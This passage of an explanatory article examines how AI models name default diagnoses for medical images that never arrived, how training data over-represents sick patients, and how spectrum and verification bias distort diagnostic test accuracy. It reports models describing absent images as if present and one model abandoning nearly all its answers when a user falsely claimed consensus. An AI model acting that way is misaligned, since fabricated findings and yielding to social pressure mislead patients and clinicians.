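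Some rewordings have less effect. For each model, Vohra also tested three paraphrases of the prompt on which it had named diagnoses most often. Paraphrasing changed the answers much less than the patient description had, about a tenth as much for Claude and a fourteenth as much for GPT-5.4. These changes were measured by Jensen–Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. A test with a few paraphrases could therefore suggest that Claude's melanoma default was robust, even though changing one noun would have removed it.

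Other phrases affect whether the model proceeds as if it had an image. The instruction "Base your statements on the visual evidence in the data" raised mirage rates on Phantom-0, the test by Asadi and colleagues. It presupposes that there is visual evidence, though it sounds like a safeguard. The line "Number of attachments: 1" presupposes the same thing and also raised the rates sharply.

An instruction to attend to the image can also have the opposite effect. In the test by Wang and colleagues, the describe-first prompt made MedGemma-4B abstain more often on covered lesions by giving it a chance to report that no lesion was visible. Asadi and colleagues asked for statements based on evidence without first asking what the evidence was. That difference may explain the opposite results, although the two tests also used different models and different kinds of missing evidence.

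Asadi and colleagues also gave GPT-5.1 multiple-choice questions without their images, either with no comment or with a statement that the image had been removed and a request for its best guess. Asking it to guess lowered its accuracy on all three question sets, two medical and one general. The general set covers 30 subjects. GPT-5.1 scored higher in 23 of them when it answered as if it had the image, higher in 5 when it was asked to guess, and the same in 2.

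They suggest that models have two modes. In the guessing mode, a model reasons cautiously from what the question contains. When it proceeds as if it had an image, it also draws on patterns learned from similar questions, including quirks of published test sets. Consistent with this, telling Gemini 3 Pro the name of the question set raised its accuracy without images. But the comparison between the modes used a single model, and the guessing prompt also asked for a written reason, so the instruction to guess was not the only difference. The comparison also measured accuracy, not whether the answers leaned towards disease. It is still unknown whether a model names fewer diseases when told to guess.

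The comparison shows that asking a model to guess about an absent image is a poor way to learn what it does when an upload fails. The image is missing from both prompts, but they get different answers.

A user's later messages can also overturn a default. In *Conviction Without Evidence* (2026), a model answered 60 Italian medical exam questions with blank placeholders instead of the images. It noted the blank image in 35 cases but abstained in only 4 to 6. When a user then falsely claimed a consensus for another option, the model gave up 98.1% of its answers. With the real images, it gave up 94.4%. So if a user suggests a diagnosis, the model's final answer may reflect the user's view more than any default.

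### How far "biased toward disease" holds

Asadi and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro leaned toward disease, and Vohra's results show the same lean in GPT-5.4 for chest X-rays and brain scans. For moles, GPT-5.4 leaned toward disease only in older white patients. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro abstained from giving a diagnosis in most of the same conditions.

The skin results also fit poorly with the simplest explanation of defaults, which is that they follow the mix of pictures in the training material. If that material contains few pictures of harmless moles, a model trained on it should not default to a harmless mole. Either it contains more of these pictures than assumed, or something else sets the default, such as written facts about how common each condition is.

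The yes-or-no tests don't settle whether there is a general bias toward disease, because the form of the question can itself produce a yes or a no. The evidence does support the narrower claim that Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.4 usually name a disease when given an open request to diagnose a chest X-ray or brain scan that never arrived.

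## Which cases get into the training material?

A case goes through several rounds of selection before it enters a training set, and most of them favour sick people over healthy ones. Someone has to see a doctor, the doctor has to order a scan or a test, and the hospital has to keep the result. An author or a teacher may then choose the case for publication. If the training set consists of questions and answers, somebody also has to write a question about the case.

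Each step leaves different people or facts out:

- Seeing a doctor leaves out people who feel well, and many whose illness is mild or passes quickly.
- Ordering a scan leaves out patients whom the doctor could reassure or treat without one.
- Keeping the result leaves out scans that have no report, are of poor quality or belong to hospitals that do not share data.
- Publishing leaves out ordinary cases and most normal results.
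- Writing questions leaves out whatever nobody thought to ask about, such as most of the diseases that a scan does not show.

If a step keeps a share *s* of the people with a disease and a share *h* of the people without it, it multiplies the odds of disease by *s*/*h*. Over several steps, these ratios multiply. As a made-up example, suppose a disease affects one person in 1,000 and each of four steps is five times as likely to keep someone with the disease as someone without it. The odds rise by a factor of 625, from 1/999 to about 0.63, so people with the disease make up 38% of the final collection, even though no single step is extreme.

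A step that keeps everyone has a ratio of 1 and doesn't change the mix. A routine hospital archive differs from a teaching file mainly because it keeps everyone. Doctors often order chest X-rays to rule something out or to check a patient before surgery, so many of the films are normal, and the hospital stores those along with the rest. Teachers need few normal films, because students need pictures in which they can see the disease, preferably including some diseases they are unlikely to see on the ward. Editors of case reports choose in a similar way, because a report needs something unusual to justify it.

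### One tumour, from the clinic to the journals

Pheochromocytoma is a rare tumour, usually of the adrenal gland, that can cause dangerous surges in blood pressure. *Does this patient have pheochromocytoma?* (Pourian, Mostafazadeh and Soltani, 2016) reviews what doctors had published about its symptoms. Each year 1 to 4 people per million develop the disease, and most doctors may see only one case in their careers. The review's figures show that the share of patients with the tumour rises as the selection of patients becomes stricter.

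| Group | Share with the tumour |
|---|---|
| People with high blood pressure | 0.1% to 1% |
| Patients at a Paris hypertension service | 0.4% (11 of 2,585) |
| People whose scan happens to show an adrenal mass | about 4% |
| Patients in published studies without a control group | 100% |

The last figure is 100% by design, but it describes most of the literature. Only seven of the 37 studies that Pourian and colleagues analysed had a control group. The other 30 covered about 2,300 patients, all with the tumour. In five of the seven controlled studies, doctors had suspected the tumour in the comparison patients and then ruled it out, so these weren't typical patients with high blood pressure either.

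Many people with the disease are also missing from the journals. In a 50-year Mayo Clinic autopsy series, doctors had not diagnosed 75% of the cases during life, even though the patients had symptoms. If a model learned from published cases, its training data could therefore contain far too many examples of this tumour but few of the forms that doctors overlook.

### Sick patients and rare diseases

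Few of the patients in a hospital archive may be healthy, even if the archive holds many normal scans. *Hurtful Words* (2020) reports that 92.7% of the samples in one set of clinical records and 89.7% in another had at least one of the diseases it tracked. In the first set, 32.7% had coronary or related heart disease and 11.4% had chronic kidney disease. In the United States, about 7% of men and 4% of women have coronary artery disease, and about 2% of each have chronic kidney disease, according to national survey figures that Chen, Gallifant and colleagues (2024) compiled for *Cross-Care*.

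By the odds rule above, people with coronary disease were roughly eight times as likely to enter these records as people without it. This is only an estimate, because the two sources define the disease differently and the national figures adjust for age. The comparison also doesn't show what share of scans were normal, since a patient with kidney disease can have a clear chest film.

The kind of care also affects which conditions appear most often in the text. *OSLAT* (2022) lists the most frequent medical terms in two collections. In one that focuses on problems requiring hospital treatment, they include coronary artery disease, heart failure and bleeding in the brain. In one from non-urgent primary care, they include pregnancy, headache, cough and sore throat. A model trained on only one of these collections would poorly reflect what doctors in the other setting see.

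Collections built for research on rare diseases are even further from ordinary practice. Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *One Score, Two Decisions*, used Phenopacket Store, a public collection of 10,374 cases, each with a confirmed diagnosis. In 4,780 of these cases (46%), the patient had a disease that affects fewer than 10 people per million. Another 1,167 (11%) had a more common disease. The rest fit neither group, some because their disease has no documented prevalence. Such a collection is useful for testing whether a model recognizes rare diseases, but it contains no healthy people, so nobody could use it to learn how often a patient has nothing wrong.

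Cases that researchers select may also be easier to diagnose than those in everyday records. *MIMIC-RD* (2026) took mentions of rare diseases directly from clinical notes, had four medical students check them, and found that language models did much worse at diagnosis than earlier work had reported. Clinical notes may describe these diseases less clearly than published cases do, although differences in the diseases tested could also contribute.

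### Which questions people write

Question writers can change the mix again without changing the images. Lotfinia and colleagues used two sets of chest X-ray questions that both draw on the MIMIC-CXR hospital archive. In the first, MS-CXR, the finding in the question is present in all 452 cases, because the set consists of findings that radiologists had marked on the films, which leaves out normal films. For the second, the researchers chose 50 films with and 50 without each of 13 findings, plus 100 normal studies. The correct answer was yes for 650 of these 1,400 questions, or 46%.

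A system that always answered yes would score 100% on the first set and 46% on the second. Neither percentage measures how common a finding is in the archive or in a population. Balancing the cases makes a better test, but if a model trained on balanced questions, each finding would be present in about half the films it was asked about, far more often than most findings occur.

VQA-RAD, a question set built from the free teaching archive MedPix, has a different mix of questions. Of the 430 yes-or-no test questions in the version Asadi and colleagues used, 201 ask whether something is present, 46 ask about size and 43 about abnormality. These counts don't show how many of the images are normal, since the answer to "Is there a fracture?" can be no. The lean toward disease is easier to see in MedXpertQA-MM, a set of expert-level exam questions, because 1,199 of its 2,000 questions ask for a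 diagnosis, and the answer to such a question is nearly always a disease.

Even a large collection from ordinary hospitals can have strong patterns in its wording. ReXVQA has about 573,000 public training questions on chest X-rays from four US health systems. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on the questions and answers, without the images. On held-out questions, it outscored the leading image-reading models and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The questions and answer options must therefore contain many clues to the right answer.

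The text that accompanies an image can also leave out the evidence for a diagnosis. In *DrVD-Bench*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out that many training sets pair a scan with a final diagnosis, such as pneumonia, but do not say where the abnormality is or what it looks like. They suggest that this is why models often did better at naming a disease than at describing the lesion. On CT scans, for example, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 71% of diagnosis questions correctly but only 28% of questions about lesions. The explanation is reasonable, but they did not test it by training models on different data.

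### Disease in text and disease in people

Language models also learn about disease from text, where how often a disease is mentioned depends on what people find worth writing about. Chen and colleagues searched the Pile, an 825-gigabyte collection of English text that developers used to train some early open models. They counted how often the names of 89 diseases appeared near words for sex or race. Only 15 of the diseases had suitable national figures for comparison. The table covers six of those 15 and adds together each disease's counts near male and female words. The last column divides that total by the average of the rates for men and women.

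| Condition | Mentions | US prevalence (men, women) | Mentions per percentage point of prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | 493,598 | 4.0%, 2.1% | 162,000 |
| Diabetes | 806,501 | 10.2%, 8.9% | 84,000 |
| Asthma | 230,864 | 5.5%, 9.6% | 31,000 |
| High blood pressure | 501,536 | 26.1%, 25.3% | 20,000 |
| Arthritis | 250,639 | 18.9%, 23.7% | 12,000 |
| Deafness | 51,062 | 18.5%, 12.3% | 3,300 |

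Heart attacks and high blood pressure get almost the same number of mentions, although high blood pressure is about eight times as common. Relative to how common they are, heart attacks get nearly 50 times as many mentions as deafness. This is reasonable, because a heart attack can kill someone within an hour, which gives writers more to say about it.

The counts are rough, because a mention near both "he" and "she" can be counted twice, and a mention with no such word nearby is not counted at all. Some of the disease names also match the survey figures poorly. The rate for deafness probably includes partial hearing loss, and the 5% to 6% prevalence listed for "perforated ulcer" is plausible only for ulcers of any kind. The comparison between heart attacks and high blood pressure is more reliable, because both names have clear meanings.

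A later study, *Diagnosing our datasets* (Jia, Sontag and Agrawal, 2025), compared online text with hospital notes. It estimated how many documents in Dolma, an open training corpus, used each of 100 medical abbreviations in its clinical sense, then counted the same abbreviations in hospital discharge notes. "AVSS" ("afebrile, vital signs stable") appeared 10,766 times in the notes but in only 12 Dolma documents. "GBM" (glioblastoma, a brain cancer) appeared 1,824 times in the notes and in about 204,000 Dolma documents. Across all the abbreviations, the two counts had a rank correlation of only 0.15, not statistically distinguishable from zero.

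Abbreviations are poor evidence that the internet has a lot of text about brain cancer and little about patients with normal temperatures, though that may be true. A website would write "no fever" in full instead of using "AVSS". The counts for "HKS", the heel-knee-shin test of coordination, were just as lopsided as those for "AVSS", although "HKS" does not mean that anything is normal. The researchers also counted documents in one source and occurrences in the other, so the units differ.

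Jia and colleagues also found that different topics in the corpus come from different writers. Research papers were the largest source for most abbreviations. Patient forums typically supplied 1% or 2% of the documents, but 56% of the documents that used "BM" to mean breast milk. A developer who removed forums or added more journals would therefore change the mix of conditions as well as the quality of the writing.

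### Do models follow the counts?

Models partly follow the counts in their training text, but not closely enough for the counts alone to predict their answers. Chen and colleagues tested this with Pythia and Mamba, two families of models trained only on the Pile. They measured the probability each model assigned to sentences such as "[Disease] patients are usually [group] in America", then ranked the groups for each disease. The rankings had almost no correlation with real prevalence and usually correlated more strongly with the Pile counts, especially for sex.

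Even so, the models' rankings often matched the counts poorly. The models ranked Hispanic people second from last for almost all 89 diseases, while the Pile counts put Indigenous people in that position for 86 of them. Larger models generally followed the counts for sex less closely than smaller ones. Part of the mismatch may come from the counting, which could not distinguish "white" as a race from "white" in "white blood cells". The test also ranked groups of people within each disease, so it did not examine which disease a model would name for a given person, the question that matters for a default diagnosis.

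*Cross-Care* tested models that are now outdated, and later studies have measured other outcomes. Jia and colleagues found that models were better at expanding an abbreviation when its meaning appeared more often in the training corpus, with rank correlations between 0.56 and 0.72. But this is a test of knowledge, and a model can answer questions about a disease accurately without naming that disease by default.

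Their work on 12 disputed medical claims may be more relevant to defaults. Models' tendency to repeat a claim tracked the share of documents supporting it more closely than the number of them. With so few claims, this is weak evidence, but it suggests that what documents say matters as well as how many there are. If a thousand web pages about melanoma say that most moles are harmless, a model might learn that from them.

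Another limit of counting is that rare diseases can take up a large share of the medical literature as a group while each one gets few mentions. A model may therefore learn very little about any particular rare disease, even from a collection that contains too much about rare diseases overall. Jiang and colleagues found that eight small open models ranked the right disease first in about 40% of cases when the disease affected at least 10 people per million, but in no more than 4.6% when it was rarer. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much larger model, reached 22.4% on the rarer group when it could reason before answering.

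Lack of text may not fully explain the gap between common and rare diseases. The gap hardly shrank when Jiang and colleagues compared diseases with similar numbers of mentions in a text corpus. But they had too few matched pairs to rule out lack of text as the cause, and they used mentions as a stand-in for each model's training data.

Changing the training corpus changes a model's biases, though not always in ways developers can foresee. *Building Trust in Clinical LLMs* (2025) compared models trained on a new 89-billion-token healthcare corpus with models trained on general web text. The healthcare models recommended opioids too often for some ethnic groups and too rarely for older people, a pattern the web-trained models did not show. The model's architecture also made a difference.

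*A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (Soetan, 2026) makes the strongest claim that models depart from their data. ClinicalBERT is a small model trained on hospital notes from the MIMIC-III database to predict missing words. Soetan took 98 sentences from those notes, inserted a patient's race and sex, and measured how the description changed the probability of words such as "agitated", "refused" and "requested". Soetan then compared each change with how often the word appears in notes about patients of that race.

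Of ClinicalBERT's 32 statistically significant associations, 21 were the opposite of those in the notes. For example, "refused" appeared about twice as often in notes about Black patients as in notes about white patients, but the model gave it a lower probability for a Black woman than for a white man. Soetan concludes that the model generates most of its bias itself and that rebalancing the training data is unlikely to be enough.

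The evidence does not support such a firm conclusion. The audit's tables list only 17 significant associations, not 32. Judging by the word frequencies in its main table, 13 of the 16 that can be checked contradict the notes, so the basic pattern holds. But some of those frequencies conflict with others in the appendix, and they appear to come from very little text. Every rate for Hispanic patients is a multiple of about 4.17 per 10,000 words, which is what a sample of 2,400 words would produce. If the sample was that small, the rate for "agitated" among these patients comes from a single occurrence.

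Even with more text, the comparison would have another problem, because Soetan took each patient's race from administrative records, while ClinicalBERT learned from the notes, which may not mention race at all. The word "refused" could be common in notes about Black patients without ever appearing near the word "Black". The model would then have had no association to learn, so its answer would not show that it had reversed one. The audit is a good reason not to assume that outputs match word counts, but it tested descriptions of behaviour, not diagnoses.

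### What developers do not publish

All these comparisons require access to the training data, which leading developers do not provide. Jia and colleagues could search Dolma, but they had to list the corpora behind Llama 3.1, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as unknown. Claude was the only model they tested that could expand "AVSS". It may have trained on more clinical notes than the others or just on more text, but outsiders cannot tell which.

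The same gap affects the default diagnoses in image tests. Outsiders do not know how many medical images Gemini 3 Pro or GPT-5.4 trained on, what share of them were normal, or whether they came mainly from hospitals, journals or teaching files. A list of sources would not be enough to explain these defaults, because developers can repeat some sources many times during training and use others only once. They also train models further on example conversations and ratings of answers, which could change a default that the original data produced.

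Asadi and colleagues offer only a hypothesis about why models describe missing images, and call for controlled training experiments to test it. A collection full of striking cases could explain Gemini 3 Pro's lean toward disease, but so could a balanced collection followed by training that rewarded the model for finding something wrong.

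## What happens when medical tests are judged on selected patients?

Selected patients can make a medical test look far better or far worse than it is. Researchers have known this since at least 1978, when Ransohoff and Feinstein reviewed a series of investigations to explain why many diagnostic tests had proved worthless after an optimistic start. *Problems of spectrum and bias in evaluating the efficacy of diagnostic tests* identified two main problems. Some studies had included too narrow a range of sick and healthy people, and others had not kept the test reading separate from the diagnosis, so one could influence the other. Ransohoff and Feinstein thought that more careful studies might have prevented the early enthusiasm for two blood tests, carcinoembryonic antigen for cancer and nitro-blue tetrazolium for bacterial infection.

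Later research explains a good deal about how selection skews what people or models learn about a disease, but much less about answers based on no evidence.

### The spectrum effect

A spectrum effect is a change in a test's accuracy caused by a change in the kinds of patients tested. It arises because some sick people are easier to detect than others, and some healthy people are easier to correctly rule out.

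Suppose a test detects 95% of severe cases of a disease and 50% of mild ones. It is also positive in 2% of healthy people and in 30% of people with a different illness that has similar signs. These four rates are the same everywhere, but a hospital and a local clinic see different patients.

| | Hospital | Clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Severe cases, as a share of patients with the disease | 80% | 20% |
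| Similar illnesses, as a share of patients without it | 50% | 10% |
| Sensitivity | 86% | 59% |
| Specificity | 84% | 95% |
| Likelihood ratio of a positive test | 5.4 | 12.3 |

The test is more sensitive at the hospital, where most cases are severe, and more specific at the clinic, where few people have an illness that resembles the disease. A positive result is therefore stronger evidence at the clinic. Bayes' rule holds in both places, but a doctor who applies it in one place with the likelihood ratio from the other will get the wrong answer.

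*The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) gives a more general account. Many diseases are a matter of degree, and doctors diagnose them by a cut-off, such as a fasting blood glucose of 7.0 mmol/L for diabetes. Random error in a measurement rarely misclassifies people far from the cut-off but often misclassifies people close to it. The accuracy of the test therefore depends on how many of the people tested are borderline.

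One study simulated moving a whole population up or down while keeping the cut-off fixed. As the disease became rarer, sensitivity fell and specificity rose, each by about 30 percentage points over the range tested, and the likelihood ratios changed about tenfold. The study also gives the hypothetical example of a pregnancy test, which would look better at an antenatal clinic than in the wider community. This is because most women at the clinic are either clearly pregnant or accompanying someone who is, while the community includes women in the first days of pregnancy.

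Cervical smears show the effect in real patients. Elie and Coste (2008), in *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases*, reanalysed a French study of 1,781 women. All had a smear test and then a colposcopy (a magnified examination of the cervix), with a biopsy if anything looked abnormal. Of the 1,320 women who had come for routine screening, 5% had precancerous changes or cancer, and the smear had a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 94%. The other 461 had come to a referral clinic because of an abnormal earlier smear. Among them, 62% had disease, and the smear had a sensitivity of 93% and a specificity of 60%. A positive smear had a likelihood ratio of 12.3 in the screening group and 2.3 in the referral group.

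The same pattern appears across many kinds of test. In 6,909 accuracy studies from Cochrane reviews, which pool the research on a medical question, higher prevalence went with higher sensitivity and lower specificity. From the quarter of studies with the lowest prevalence to the quarter with the highest, the odds that a test would detect a sick patient rose by a factor of 1.47, and the odds that it would give a healthy one a negative result roughly halved. A test with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity in the lowest quarter would have about 85% sensitivity and 81% specificity in the highest.

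In a smaller set of 416 studies, grouped into 23 meta-analyses, specificity again fell as prevalence rose, but sensitivity did not change consistently. Only eight of the meta-analyses showed a statistically significant link between prevalence and either measure. Usher-Smith and colleagues report that specificity fell by an average of 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points for each percentage-point rise in prevalence. In the studies of CT scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, prevalence ranged from 25% to 82%. Across that range, estimated sensitivity rose from 69% to 98% and estimated specificity fell from 97% to 58%.

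The choice of study affects how a doctor interprets a positive scan. If a patient has a 30% chance of an embolism before the scan, using the likelihood ratio for a prevalence of 30% raises the estimate to 89%. Using the ratio from a setting where 57% of patients have an embolism raises it only to 73%.

This doesn't mean that prevalence itself changes a test's accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of sick people the test detects, so adding healthy people to a study cannot change it. But prevalence is associated with things that do affect accuracy, such as how ill the patients are and what else they might have. In a second simulation, Usher-Smith and colleagues show that accuracy can differ even when prevalence does not. With 20% of people diseased in both cases, sensitivity was 85% and specificity 95% when the population formed a single continuous range, compared with 98% and 99% when sick and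 healthy people formed two well-separated groups with few borderline cases.

### Real differences and biased estimates

A spectrum effect can reflect a real difference between populations rather than a flaw in a study. *Sensitivity is not an intrinsic property of a diagnostic test* (Lunet, Peleteiro and colleagues, 2009) examined stomach biopsies from 106 people with indigestion in Portugal and 102 in Mozambique. Pathologists looked for the bacterium *Helicobacter pylori* under a microscope, and their results were compared with a DNA test, which was treated as definitive. Nearly everyone was infected, 98.1% of the Portuguese patients and 93.1% of the Mozambicans. But pathologists detected the infection in 100 of 104 infected Portuguese patients (96.2%) and in only 63 of 95 infected Mozambicans (66.3%).

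This is probably because the Mozambicans carried fewer bacteria. Among patients who tested positive by both methods, 20.6% of the Mozambicans had only mild colonization, compared with 5.0% of the Portuguese. The same experienced pathologists read the samples from both countries, so differences in skill are an unlikely explanation. Each sensitivity is a fair estimate for its own group, but it would be a mistake to apply the Portuguese figure to patients in Maputo.

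A study's estimate of a test's accuracy is biased if it is wrong for the patients it is meant to describe, usually because the study left out difficult cases. Usher-Smith and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary family doctor who wants a test for bacterial infection in people with coughs and colds. In one study, researchers tried the test on 40 infected patients from a hospital's ear, nose and throat clinic and 60 comparison patients from its orthopaedic clinic. Sensitivity and specificity were both 97%. In a second study, in the general population, sensitivity was 72% and specificity was 92%. If 10% of the doctor's own patients have a bacterial infection, a patient who tests positive has a 78% chance of being infected according to the hospital figures, but a 50% chance according to the general-population figures.

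The doctor in this example uses the right prevalence but still gets the wrong answer from the hospital figures, because Bayes' rule corrects for how common the disease is but not for how obvious the cases were. The same problem limits what a developer can achieve by adjusting a model's prior to the clinic that uses it.

*Understanding the Direction of Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Test Accuracy* (Kohn, Carpenter and Newman, 2013) describes the extreme version as comparing the "sickest of the sick" with the "wellest of the well". Leaving out severe illness other than the target disease can matter as much as leaving out mild cases of it. One of the paper's examples is BNP, a blood test for acute heart failure in patients who arrive at an emergency department short of breath. In one study, 72 of the 842 patients without acute heart failure had a chronically weak heart but were breathless for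 another reason, such as bronchitis. The test's specificity was 76%, and it would have been about 82% if the study had excluded those 72 patients, whom an emergency doctor cannot exclude in practice.

How researchers recruit patients can have an even larger effect. Kohn and colleagues compare three studies of bedside ultrasound for blood clots in the leg. Two recruited a total of 146 patients when it was convenient and found a sensitivity of 100%. The third enrolled all 183 eligible patients, required the operator to answer yes or no even when the image was unclear, and found a sensitivity of 70%. The convenience samples may have left out unclear scans, although the studies could also have differed in other ways.

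*Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* (Pavlou, Kurtz and Song, 2021) cites a review of 184 studies of test accuracy. In that review, studies that recruited sick and healthy people separately overestimated a test's performance about threefold compared with studies that recruited them together.

Elie and Coste use "spectrum bias" whenever a test's likelihood ratios differ between groups of patients, even if the study is sound. Usher-Smith and colleagues prefer "spectrum effect" because variation between groups is a normal property of tests. Their usage is clearer because it keeps "bias" for estimates that are wrong.

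### Referral and verification bias

To measure a test's accuracy, researchers need to know which patients really have the disease. That usually takes a definitive test, such as a biopsy or an angiogram (an X-ray of the blood vessels). Because the definitive test may be expensive, unpleasant or risky, doctors send only some patients for it. Referral bias is the distortion that arises when doctors referred a study's patients because of their risk or test result. Verification bias is a form of referral bias in which the first test's result determines who gets the definitive test. Many authors use the two terms interchangeably.

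Doctors often have good reasons for this selection. De Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues (2011) give two examples in *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies*. When a PET scan is used to look for the spread of cancer of the oesophagus, a doctor can take a biopsy from a spot that lights up, but has nothing to biopsy if no spot does. Doctors also now consider it unethical to perform an angiogram of the lungs on someone at low risk of an embolism, because the procedure can cause serious complications.

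The bias is predictable because most patients who test negative drop out of the study. Some of them have the disease, and without these missed cases the test's sensitivity looks too high. The rest are healthy people whom the test correctly cleared, and without them its specificity looks too low.

Kohn and colleagues describe an extreme case, a study of pain in the lower right abdomen as a sign of appendicitis. All 1,366 children in the study had had their appendix removed. The pain was present in 96% of those who turned out to have appendicitis and 95% of those who did not, a likelihood ratio of 1. Surgeons seldom operate on a child without this pain, so the ratio mostly reflects how they choose their patients and doesn't show that the pain is worthless as a sign.

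*Effects of adjustment for referral bias on the sensitivity and specificity* (2002) measured the bias in stress SPECT, a common heart test that scans blood flow to the heart muscle during exercise or under a drug that imitates its effects. Over ten years, 14,273 patients without known coronary disease had the scan, and 1,853 of them (13%) had an angiogram within three months. The scan had been abnormal in 95% of those 1,853. The table shows the scan's apparent accuracy in the patients who had an angiogram and its accuracy after correction by two formulas.

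| | Apparent | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 98% | 65% or 67% |
| Specificity | 13% | 67% or 75% |
| Likelihood ratio of an abnormal scan | 1.1 | 2.0 or 2.7 |
| Likelihood ratio of a normal scan | 0.15 | 0.44 or 0.52 |

Only about 90 of the patients who had an angiogram had a normal scan, so the apparent specificity was almost bound to be low. For a patient with a 30% chance of coronary disease before the scan, the likelihood ratios from the apparent figures imply that an abnormal scan would raise the chance only to 32%, and a normal one would lower it to 6%. With the corrected figures, an abnormal scan raises it to between 46% and 54%, and a normal one lowers it only to between 16% and 18%. A doctor who trusted the uncorrected study would therefore ignore too many abnormal scans and be too reassured by normal ones.

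### Correcting for verification bias

Begg and Greenes published an early correction method in 1983. De Groot and colleagues explain that it uses the verified patients to estimate how many of the unverified ones have the disease, with separate estimates for those who tested positive and those who tested negative.

Suppose 1,000 patients take a test. Doctors order the definitive test for most of those who test positive, but for only a tenth of those who test negative.

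| | Test positive | Test negative |
|---|---|---|
| All patients | 200 | 800 |
| Verified by the definitive test | 180 | 80 |
| Verified, with the disease | 90 | 4 |
| Verified, without the disease | 90 | 76 |
| *Estimate for all patients: with the disease* | *100* | *40* |
| *Estimate for all patients: without the disease* | *100* | *760* |

A naive analysis uses only the verified patients. Of the 94 with the disease, 90 tested positive, so the sensitivity is 95.7%. Of the 166 without it, 76 tested negative, so the specificity is 45.8%.

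The correction takes the share of verified patients in each group who have the disease and applies it to the whole group. Half of the verified positives have it, so about 100 of all 200 positives should. Among the verified negatives, 4 of 80 have it, or 5%, so about 40 of all 800 negatives should. That makes 140 patients with the disease, of whom 100 tested positive, so the sensitivity is 71.4%. Of the 860 without the disease, 760 tested negative, so the specificity is 88.4%. Only 14% of all patients have the disease, compared with 36% of the verified patients.

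The same shortcut works here as for the selection steps for training material. Doctors verified 90% of positives and 10% of negatives, so a positive result was 9 times as likely to be verified. Among sick patients in the study, this multiplies the odds of a positive test by 9, from 100 to 40 (2.5) to 90 to 4 (22.5). Dividing the apparent odds by 9 gives the true odds, and from them the true sensitivity. Finding the true specificity instead requires multiplying by 9 the apparent odds that a healthy patient tested negative.

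The method assumes that, among patients with the same test result, the choice of whom to verify is as good as random. But a doctor is more likely to order an angiogram for a patient with a normal scan if the patient has chest pain or a family history of heart disease. The verified negatives are then more likely to have the disease than the unverified ones, and the method overcorrects. If only 2% of the 720 unverified negatives in the example had the disease, instead of 5%, the true sensitivity would be about 84%, not 71.4%. De Groot and colleagues point out that nobody can test the assumption with the study's own data, because the information that would reveal the problem is missing.

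The corrected sensitivity also depends on very few patients. Each verified negative represents ten people, so the estimate of 40 missed cases comes from four patients. With two cases among the 80 verified negatives, the corrected sensitivity would be 83%, and with six it would be 62.5%, while the naive figure would hardly change. De Groot and colleagues recommend multiple imputation when doctors' decisions depended on more than the test result. This method fills in each missing diagnosis several times using everything known about the patient, and the spread of the results shows the uncertainty, but it cannot account for reasons that nobody recorded.

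These weaknesses matter for the largest corrections in the literature. *Referral Bias in the Diagnostic Performance of Exercise Testing with Imaging* describes an adjustment based on published referral rates and the methods of Begg and Greenes. In 21 studies with 49,006 patients, doctors sent 42.5% of patients with an abnormal exercise test for cardiac catheterization, the procedure used for a coronary angiogram, but only 4.0% of those with a normal one. The adjustment lowered the sensitivity of exercise echocardiography, an ultrasound test of the heart, from 84% to 34% and raised its specificity from 77% to 99%. For exercise perfusion imaging, which includes SPECT, it lowered sensitivity from 85% to 38% and raised specificity from 69% to 99%.

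The shortcut gives nearly the same result. Dividing the odds for a sensitivity of 84% by 10.6, the ratio of the referral rates, gives odds that correspond to a sensitivity of 33%. Almost all of the fall therefore comes from the difference in referral rates, and it is only as reliable as the assumption that doctors went by the test result alone. The direction of the bias is well established, but its size is uncertain, partly because the adjustment combined accuracy figures from earlier meta-analyses with referral rates from other studies. If the accuracy studies had verified more of their patients with normal results than doctors usually do, the adjustment would overcorrect. That may partly explain why it put the sensitivity of perfusion imaging at 38%, while the 2002 study of SPECT, which used its own patients' records, put it at 65% to 67%.

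### How far the analogy with AI goes

An AI model that diagnoses disease is a diagnostic test, so the spectrum effect applies to it. Pavlou and colleagues, drawing on work by Park, warn that researchers often first validate AI algorithms on separately chosen groups of sick and healthy patients. This design leaves out patients with conditions that resemble the disease and patients with several illnesses at once, so the algorithm may look more accurate than it will be in use. This argument is based on study design and does not measure how much accuracy any particular algorithm loses.

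Language models' poor results on everyday clinical notes in *MIMIC-RD* may partly reflect this problem. The balanced chest X-ray questions from Lotfinia and colleagues also use separately chosen groups, but both groups came from one hospital archive. The comparison patients were therefore not unusually healthy, so the results should be less inflated than in a study that used volunteers.

The parallel with default beliefs is less direct. Suppose someone trains a model on the 260 verified cases from the example of 1,000 patients, and it learns the proportions perfectly. With no information about a patient, it would estimate a 36% chance of disease, when the true figure is 14%, because the selection skewed the model's prior just as it skewed the sample.

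The same model would not make this error if it were given the result of the first test. Among verified patients, half of those who test positive and 5% of those who test negative have the disease, and the same is true among all patients. Selecting patients by test result distorts sensitivity and specificity but doesn't change these probabilities, provided that nothing else influenced who was verified. The model could therefore give the right probability for every complete record and still have a default that is two and a half times too high, an error that would appear only when the test result was missing.

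Selection by diagnosis has the opposite effect. Kohn and colleagues describe a study of spinal epidural abscess, a dangerous infection near the spinal cord. It compared 63 patients who had an abscess with 126 who had back pain from other causes. The researchers had chosen two comparison patients for each case, so one patient in three had the disease. Fever, spine pain and a neurological deficit occurred together in five patients with an abscess and one without. The study reported that 83% of patients with all three signs had an abscess.

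The likelihood ratio in that study is 10. If 1 in 1,000 emergency patients with back pain had an abscess (a made-up figure), the three signs together would raise the chance to about 1%, not 83%. A model trained on these 189 patients would have the wrong default estimate, and its estimate would still be wrong after it was given the signs.

The way cases were selected thus determines whether a model's answers to complete questions are skewed along with its default. An editor who publishes a case because of its diagnosis skews both. A doctor who orders a scan because of a blood test may skew only the default, if the model always sees the blood test. Real training collections mix these kinds of selection, and models do not learn proportions perfectly, so the medical arithmetic can show what kind of error to expect but not its size.

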